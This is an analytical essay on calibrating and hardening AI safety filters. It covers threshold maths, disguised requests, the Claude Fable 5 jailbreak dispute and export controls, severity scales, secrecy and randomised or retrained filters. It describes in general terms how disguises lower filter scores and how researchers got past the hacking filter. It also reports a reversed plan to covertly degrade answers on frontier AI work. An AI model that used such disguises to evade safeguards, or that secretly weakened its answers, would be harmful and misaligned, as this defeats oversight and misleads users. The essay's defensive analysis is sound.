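Filters have the same problem as requests for confirmation. If a filter blocks too much, honest users get frustrated and look for a way around it, and if it blocks too little, it doesn't stop attackers. The developer makes this tradeoff mainly by choosing the threshold.

### The best threshold without an attacker

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Let B be the cost of blocking a harmless request and H the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Allowing the request has an expected cost of pH. Blocking is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

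p > B/(B + H)

If blocking a harmless request costs $1 and missing a harmful one costs $10,000, the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, including one that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

A filter usually produces a score, which the developer has to relate to a probability. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the filter blocks every request that scores above 2, it blocks 2.3% of harmless requests and misses 2.3% of harmful ones.

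The two curves are equally high at 2, so a score of 2 is no evidence either way. Each point above that multiplies the odds of harm by e⁴, or about 55. If there are 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, the odds that a request scoring 2 is harmful are 1 to 10,000. At the costs above, blocking becomes worthwhile at exactly those odds, so 2 is the best threshold.

### What a disguise changes

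Suppose attackers find a disguise that lowers a harmful request's score by 2 points. Half of the disguised requests then get through. To bring the miss rate back to 2.3%, the developer has to lower the threshold to 0, which blocks half of all harmless requests.

The table gives the expected cost for every 10,000 harmless requests and one disguised harmful one.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Disguised requests missed | Expected cost |
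|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | $5,228 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | $3,173 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | $5,228 |

At these costs, restoring the old miss rate is as expensive as doing nothing. The best threshold is 1, but it produces far more of both kinds of error than there were before the disguise, when the expected cost was only $455.

The rule p > B/(B + H) still holds, but the attacker has made the old probabilities wrong. A score of 1 used to mean that a request was almost certainly harmless. A developer who doesn't know about the disguise will still believe this and leave the threshold at 2.

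If blocked requests go to a weaker model, a wrong block costs less because the user still gets an answer. If this cost, B, drops from $1 to 10 cents, the best threshold against disguised requests falls from 1 to −0.15, and the filter should divert 56% of harmless requests. This helps explain how Anthropic could justify diverting almost all biology requests when it launched Claude Fable 5.

The harms from a miss and from a wrong block are both hard to estimate. A miss can give an attacker much more than one answer, because the attacker can reuse a successful disguise. A wrong block can cause harm, for example if an engineer can't get help with a security flaw and leaves it unfixed.

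### The safety margin

A filter with a safety margin blocks any request that doesn't look clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected this to frustrate users.

After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's hacking filter should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
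|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing working attacks | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

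A filter will have difficulty applying the boundary between the two middle categories. Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, and is less worried about the rest. But a request to check some code looks the same whether the code's flaws are obvious or extremely subtle. Even a filter that checks the answer may not be capable enough to judge whether a weaker model could have found the same flaw. A wide margin is one way to cope with that uncertainty.

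The safety margin also limits what some jailbreaks achieve. Suppose the threshold is 1, a low-risk request scores 1.5 and a dangerous one scores 4. A disguise that lowers each score by 1 gets the low-risk request through at 0.5, but the filter still blocks the dangerous one at 3. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak because only requests in the safety margin get through. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing, and a universal jailbreak gets it to do a whole class of them.

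This protection works only if the disguise lowers the score modestly. In a real blind spot, a dangerous request may score as low as an ordinary question about cooking, so a margin wide enough to catch it would also block too many harmless requests. A minor jailbreak can also be an early warning, because it shows that a disguise can lower scores, and the attacker may find a way to lower them further.

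### The Amazon report and the export controls

In the month before it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that government testers, outside organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

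The British government's AI Security Institute still developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own model card for this. CNAS doesn't specify how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked for, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's claim.

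Within days of the launch, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the hacking filter. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The technique took advantage of the similarity between the early steps of defenders' and attackers' work, since both need to find flaws.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

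The two sides disagreed about what the researchers had achieved. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports, based on unnamed officials, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Officials also accused the company of dismissing their concerns. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

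Anthropic described the finding as a minor jailbreak that reached only the safety margin. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Those three and five other models could also produce the single demonstration.

Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who has advised on international export controls for technology, read outside research on getting around Fable 5's safeguards. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes her view that the result was "not a guardrail bypass" but the routine work of finding, fixing and testing flaws. Anthropic had given her the research, but dozens of other experts reached a similar conclusion in an open letter. They also complained that Fable 5's filters were so sensitive that they had become "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch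 day".

The evidence strongly suggests that the flaws and code in the Amazon report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The officials' claim about full hacking abilities would be far more serious, but Fox Business reports no evidence for it beyond their word. According to Moussouris, Fable 5 refused the researchers' initial request, and they got a useful result only after several manual steps. That should worry a developer even if the work was harmless, because the filter blocked the initial request but then allowed closely related work.

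The experts' argument is also compatible with regulation. Senator Mark Warner, who wants more scrutiny of AI's security risks, told CyberScoop that export restrictions might sometimes be justified but needed clear rules and consistent standards. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process. It objects to recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak, since every company's safeguards have such weaknesses.

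### Blocking one reported technique

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Training a new classifier probably blocked far fewer harmless requests than lowering the threshold alone would have. In the earlier example, half of disguised requests got through at a threshold of 2. Blocking 99% of them by moving the threshold would require lowering it to about −0.33, where the filter would block 63% of harmless requests. New training can raise the scores of requests that use the reported technique while changing most other scores less.

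But the improvement can be narrow. A result above 99% on one technique doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations that Amazon's researchers never tried. Anthropic also gives no figure for the increase in false positives, so outsiders can't calculate how much more legitimate work the patch blocks. Some of that work is debugging, which Anthropic's own list classifies as benign.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald reports that CAISI approved the new ones before the government lifted the controls. This is meaningful support from outside testers, though error rates would be more useful than a general verdict. CAISI's verdict is also consistent with the British institute's quick jailbreak, because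 skilled attackers can defeat a filter within days even if it is much stronger than its competitors.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that by then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

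An episode like this can push a company to set a threshold that blocks too much. Anthropic lost its best public model for nearly three weeks over a reported miss, while no government is likely to withdraw a model because it refuses to debug code. For the company, H now includes the risk of a shutdown, even when the answer itself would do little harm. Without any regulation, companies would probably block too little, because other people would suffer most of the damage from a successful attack.

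### The August biology update

In biology, Anthropic started with an extremely low threshold and then relaxed it. The company had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. That work is often hard to separate from medicine. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

Anthropic argues that a very broad filter let it release Fable 5 for other uses while it worked on a more precise one. Waiting for the more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. This is a good argument for a temporary setting, since most people who wanted to use the model for programming didn't need its biology skills. But the broad filter served biologists poorly, because they got a weaker model for most of their questions.

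Over the next several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, consulting experts inside and outside the company and describing harmless uses in more detail. It then generated new training examples from the rules and retrained the filter, which led to the 85% drop in biology fallbacks.

That figure is mostly about false positives. On misses, Anthropic reports only having checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses. The announcement gives no miss rate for plain requests or jailbreaks.

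An 85% fall in fallbacks is consistent with very different changes in security. The filter from the earlier example has a threshold of 0 and blocks half of harmless requests. Cutting those blocks by 85% means raising the threshold to 1.44. If nothing else changes, the share of plain harmful requests that get through is still about 0.5%, but the share of disguised ones rises from 2.3% to 29%. To keep the share of disguised ones at 2.3%, retraining would have to raise their average score by 1.44 as well.

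Anthropic says the filter became better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, so the company probably didn't just raise the threshold. But the filter could score very well on undisguised harmful requests either way. The most useful number would be its miss rate on disguised requests before and after the update.

Outside tests from around the launch can't provide that number. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful goals, but it dates from June. FAR.AI's test, in which Fable 5's safeguards held, came out in July.

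Newer evaluations try to measure both errors. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, which makes it harder to score well by refusing everything. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. Still, anyone who designs a single score has to decide how many wrong refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer, which amounts to choosing B and H. A hospital and a video-game company might reasonably choose differently, so they would need to see the two error rates separately.

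### Different settings for different users

A developer who uses a single score threshold treats everyone as equally likely to be an attacker. If the developer knows that some accounts are riskier than others, the rule p > B/(B + H) implies a different score threshold for each group, because the same score corresponds to a different probability of harm in each.

The table uses the original curves and costs, for which the best threshold was 2. It compares an ordinary account with accounts whose odds of sending a harmful request are 100 times higher or lower. The developer sets each threshold for plain requests, and the last column shows the effect of an attacker using the two-point disguise.

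| Account | Best threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Plain harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 0.85 | 20% | 0.08% | 12% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Verified | 3.15 | 0.08% | 20% | 88% |

OpenAI trained its stricter setting for higher-risk Astra accounts into the model itself, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In principle, this could work better than lowering a filter's threshold, because the protected model can understand disguises that a small filter misses. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, a combination that changing a threshold alone can't achieve.

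In the table, an honest user whom the company wrongly rates as higher risk gets blocked almost nine times as often as one with an ordinary account. If those blocks also counted as evidence of risk, the account's rating might never return to normal.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. In security, Anthropic plans to keep blocking high-risk dual-use requests to Fable 5 until it can limit them to known good actors. Verifying users seems better than using one filter for both a student and a vaccine laboratory, because a user's identity and workplace provide information that isn't in the request.

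Verification also gives attackers a new target. Someone who steals a verified account, or gets one under false pretences, faces a filter that misses most disguised requests. The developer then underestimates the risk of both the account and the requests. Developers should keep monitoring verified users and make it easy to suspend them. Verification helps here because the developer knows whom to contact and the user has more to lose.

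### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over the Amazon report was partly about severity, which the industry had no common way to measure. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with other companies, for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

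The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
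- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find scores 0.

Adding the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can't lower it, but they can raise it, for instance if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

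Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without any change to the model or its safeguards. This scoring makes sense for measuring the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it also makes a company's failures look less serious when its competitors release capable models with weak safeguards.

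Adding the four scores is reasonable if each point multiplies risk by a similar factor, because adding points is then like multiplying the underlying quantities. But discoverability can jump from the lowest score to the highest in an afternoon if someone posts a secret technique online, while capability gain usually changes more slowly. So developers should probably rate a powerful secret jailbreak partly by what would happen if it leaked.

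CNAS proposes a different set of four axes. Its "universality" is close to breadth in Anthropic's draft, "unlocks" to capability gain, and "diffusion" to discoverability. The fourth, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and agent tasks. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, although an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do much more than answer a question.

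By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0 because weaker models could do the same work. By the officials' account, it would score highly for both capability gain and breadth. The scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but it would have shown that the evidence that mattered was what else the technique could make Fable 5 do.

Someone outside the AI companies also has to assign the scores. An AI Frontiers article co-written by Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, reports that the companies listen to researchers but dispute how severe their findings are and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak and tests it on other companies' models.

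Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system in November modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale should at least make it harder for a company to redefine "minor" after each incident, but a company that scores jailbreaks of its own models still has an interest in finding that weaker models could have given the same help.

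## Whether to hide, publish or vary the limits

Anthropic's draft scale gives a lower score to jailbreaks that are hard for attackers to discover, which seems to favour keeping a filter's limits secret. Cryptographers have distrusted this kind of secrecy since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

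### What could serve as the key

A cipher's key is a short secret that its owner can change at any time. If the key is stolen, the owner can pick a new one and keep using the same system. A filter that learned from examples has no obvious equivalent of a key.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set two conditions for a secret in a machine-learning defence. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by sending queries. The table applies these conditions to four things a developer might keep secret.

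| Possible secret | Easy to replace? | Safe from someone sending queries? |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's weights | No, because retraining takes hours or days | No, because every answer depends on them |
| The threshold | Yes | No, because trial and error can narrow it down |
| The rules the filter enforces | No, because new rules would change the filter's purpose | No, because plain requests on many subjects reveal most of them |
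| A fresh random draw for each request | Yes, because it changes every time | Yes, because past draws don't reveal the next one |

Only the random draw meets both conditions. Carlini and colleagues accept that it is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the defence doesn't also rely on keeping the odds secret.

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes using a secret key to transform each input before it reaches the classifier. Each copy of the system, such as the one in each self-driving car, could have its own key, so an attack prepared on one copy might fail on another. But training becomes more complex, and the idea probably suits images better than language, because a filter built on a language model needs readable text.

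### What secrecy gains and loses

Secrecy can slow attackers down. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that a well-built system may be harder to attack if its owner doesn't disclose how it works, but they object to making secrecy the main protection. A secret limit can also be narrower, because a developer has less need to block the harmless requests around it if attackers don't know where it is.

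But attackers can discover hidden limits. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) argues that keeping a design secret helps little, because an insider could leak the model or someone with a device that runs it could reverse-engineer the software. Running a filter on a company's own servers prevents that kind of reverse-engineering, but attackers can still learn what the filter blocks from its answers.

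Secrecy also discourages honest outsiders from testing the system. Park and Park (2026) use game theory in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* to work out who would find a system's flaws first. They assume that criminals usually gain more from a flaw than honest researchers do, and that a closed system is harder to study than an open one.

Suppose two hackers each choose one of two equally valuable systems, one open and one closed. Each hacker has a 20% chance of being a criminal. If they choose the same system, each has an even chance of finding its flaw first. Finding a flaw first is worth $2,000 to an honest researcher and $10,000 to a criminal. The open system is free to study, and the closed one costs $2,000.

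Honest researchers can't profit from the closed system, so they all choose the open one. A criminal can expect $7,000 from the closed system and $6,000 from the open one, where there is more competition. Criminals therefore choose the closed system, and one of them finds its flaw first 36% of the time. If both systems were open and the hackers chose between them at random, a criminal would find any given system's flaw first only 15% of the time.

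Park and Park prove that the same pattern holds with many systems if there are enough hackers and at least some honest ones can study open systems for free. Their model leaves out what happens after the discovery. This matters for AI filters, because an honest report may lead to a repair that stops one jailbreak but not close variants. Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study of the question, so the case against secrecy still rests mainly on theory and the experience of security professionals.

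A company can get the benefits of openness without publishing everything. Park and Park count bug bounties and promises not to sue researchers as forms of openness, because these also make honest testing more worthwhile.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with a hidden limit on help with frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective through methods that included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal signals. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

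Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also affect people willing to break those terms.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing access in an underhand way "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

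Anthropic reversed the decision the next day, so flagged requests would now get the same visible fallback as those about hacking and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time. An invisible limit could be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner with very few false positives. The company called this the wrong tradeoff and apologised. It also warned that users might now see more false positives, but did not estimate how many.

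Anthropic was right that hiding a limit slows probing. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 80% of a certain kind of task, and a hidden limit reduces this to 50%. An attacker would need to try about 25 tasks with known answers to be 95% sure whether a disguise had worked. If the fallback were visible instead, the attacker could learn from one request that a disguise had failed.

That is a real delay, but a competitor with a large budget can easily run 25 tests. An honest researcher has no reason to run them and would probably blame a poor answer on the difficulty of the problem. The secrecy could therefore mislead honest users for much longer than a determined attacker.

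A hidden false positive is also worse than a visible one. A user who sees a fallback can reword the question, switch to another company's model or complain, but one who doesn't know about the limit may build on a bad answer. Without complaints, the developer loses one of its main ways to check whether false positives really are rare.

Making the limit visible addressed Lambert's objection to the secrecy but not Howard's objection to the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic kept it and also cited national security as a reason, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). For example, the company doesn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

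### Publishing what a filter should block

Anthropic was much more open about Fable 5's hacking filter. It later published its list of what the filter should block and allow, and invited researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The list also names subjects the filter isn't meant to cover, such as cheating in games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of these subjects, but doesn't say which ones.

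This list can help an attacker somewhat. It classes taking malware apart to study it as benign, but debugging malware as prohibited, so an attacker might try to present debugging as study. But a few dozen plain requests would reveal much of the same information, and most attackers could guess that a filter for hacking allows ordinary defensive work.

The list doesn't reveal the filter's blind spots, so an attacker still has to test the filter to find them. Anthropic can also keep the filter's threshold, training examples and test prompts private while publishing the intended boundary.

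Honest users gain more than attackers do from a published list of limits. A programmer whose debugging request triggers the filter can check the list, see that the block was a mistake and report it. Outside testers need the list too, because they can't count false positives without knowing what the developer meant to allow.

Temporary secrecy is easier to justify for a working jailbreak. Hall and colleagues describe coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the developer has had time to fix it. With AI models, several companies may need that time, since a jailbreak for one company's model sometimes works on another's.

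### Choosing a filter at random

A developer can vary a limit instead of hiding it. Suppose a company has two filters with opposite blind spots. One misses requests disguised as code, and the other misses requests disguised as stories. The company can run only one of them on each request.

A system might have two filters, each of which misses a different disguise. If the system always runs the same filter, an attacker who finds the disguise that filter misses gets through every time. If it chooses between the filters at random with even odds, either disguise works only half the time, even if the attacker knows both filters perfectly.

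But the attacker can try again. With k attempts without penalty, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 87.5% for three attempts and 99.9% for ten. The random choice therefore gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

Varying the limits works much better if the first catch ends the attacker's access. If each attempt has a 1/2 chance of being caught, an account gets an average of one harmful answer before it loses access (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1). If a new account costs $10, each harmful answer costs the attacker about $10. With a fixed filter, one account could use the same disguise indefinitely.

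Ending access after one catch is harsh on honest users. If the filters wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of losing the account. Waiting for three catches would reduce this chance to about 8%, but the attacker would average three successes per account. Randomising also fails if one message can combine both disguises, because neither filter would catch it.

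In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the advantage of repeating an attack the "Nag Factor". If a randomised classifier is right about an input with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of being right 100 times in a row. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating an input.

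Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who kept resubmitting the same image, the randomised version did worse than one that reused the same noise, at every setting they tried. They advise developers to avoid randomness when possible.

Their other experiments gave more mixed results. For two of three image defences, fixed versions resisted attack about as well as random ones. For the third, the fixed version classified 67% of attacked images correctly, compared with 88% for the random version. Alternating between just two noise patterns raised the figure to 83%, so a little variation provided most of the benefit.

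Randomness is more useful while an attacker is still mapping the filter. A search that repeatedly halves the range can go wrong if answers near the boundary vary between tries, so the attacker has to repeat each query. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, found that added randomness made a spam and intrusion detector more robust. The developer therefore has to consider whether attackers will mostly be finding disguises or reusing them.

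A developer can make exact repeats useless to an attacker by using a secret key to assign each message to one of the filters, so that the same message always goes to the same filter. But changing a word may send the message to a different filter. Unless the developer also limits attempts, the secret key works only against attackers who don't reword their messages.

### Lessons from airport security

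Researchers have studied random defences for years in security games, in which a defender has too few guards to protect every target. The defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker watches long enough to learn the odds before choosing a target. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) points out that the attacker still doesn't know where the guards will be at a particular time. The defender can therefore make the odds public as long as the result of each random draw stays secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

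*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that began choosing the times and places of road checkpoints and dog patrols at the airport in August 2007. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), safety experts estimated how much an attack on each terminal would benefit the attacker and harm the defender. The police continued to use the program for ten years.

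When a company chooses between two filters at random, the best odds are often uneven. Suppose one filter has a blind spot that costs $9,000 each time an attacker exploits it, and the other has one that costs $1,000. With even odds, the attacker chooses the first blind spot, and the average loss is $4,500 per attempt. If the company runs the first filter only 10% of the time, the average loss is $900 whichever blind spot the attacker chooses. That is the lowest average loss the company can achieve against an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible.

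*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using security games to oversee AI systems. The comparison with airport security is weakest on repeated attempts, because a chatbot user whose request triggers a filter can usually try again, unlike someone the police catch with a bomb. Airport experts can also estimate the harm an attack would do at each terminal, whereas a filter's developer may not know about its worst blind spot.

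Random checks may be more useful inside a cascade. In the earlier example, a cheap first filter let 945,000 messages a day through without a second check. Sending a random 10% of those to the better filter would add $945 to the daily bill of $650. An attacker whose disguise fooled only the first filter would get nine messages through on average before a random check caught one. Checking 1% would add only about $95, but the attacker would get an average of 99 messages through. As before, this assumes the company ends the attacker's access after the first catch.

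### Retraining on new attacks

A developer can also change the limit by training the filter on each new attack, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this routinely for a 1.7-billion-parameter filter at the Chinese security company Sangfor.

Each round begins when staff confirm that something harmful is getting past the filter and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system keeps every example that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, along with some of the easier ones. It trains a new filter on these examples and those kept from earlier rounds.

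A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, so staff took over.

The table shows how the filter's F1 scores changed over six rounds. The system trained on classical Chinese disguises in round 1, gambling assistance in round 4 and requests disguised in mathematical notation in round 6. Ming and colleagues used examples from customers and a published attack to test performance on the mathematical disguises.

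| After round | Classical Chinese | Gambling assistance | Mathematical notation, from customers | Mathematical notation, published attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 72.7 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 71.5 |
| 1 | 96.7 | 58.1 | 57.4 | 78.2 |
| 2 | 96.1 | 55.5 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 95.6 | 60.0 | 64.7 | 74.7 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 66.6 | 74.2 |
| 5 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 68.7 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 96.2 | 98.2 | 97.0 | 92.4 |

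The filter improved greatly on each threat after training on it and kept nearly all of that improvement, but it improved much less on threats it hadn't yet trained on. Someone seeking help with gambling could have ignored the first three updates, because they left the filter almost as weak on that subject as before. Retraining is therefore less effective than changing a cipher's key, which makes everything the enemy knew about the old key useless.

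Retraining can also open new gaps. In round 2, which dealt with false claims about territory, the score on the published mathematical attack fell from 78.2 to 70.8, but the score on similar customer examples rose, so the fall may partly reflect the choice of test. In round 5, an extra training step raised the score on role-play disguises from 93.5 to 98.4 but cut the score on customers' mathematical disguises from 73.2 to 68.7. The lower score was still slightly better than the one after round 4.

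The automatic release check could miss such losses. It requires a score of at least 95 on the new threat and allows a drop of up to five points on any older one. It doesn't check threats that the filter has never trained on. It also compares each version only with the one before, so a filter could lose a few points on the same threat each round. Comparing each new score with the best earlier one would catch this gradual decline.

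Attackers might also try to corrupt the training by sending misleading examples. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step partly to prevent this. But they measured the results on fixed test sets, so it isn't clear how well the final filter would resist attackers who adapted to it.

The 16 to 24 hours also start only when somebody notices the attack. Sangfor's automatic search for new kinds of harm alerts staff once it finds at least 30 similar conversations. That works well against a popular technique, but an attacker who needs only a few answers could finish long before the next round of training begins.
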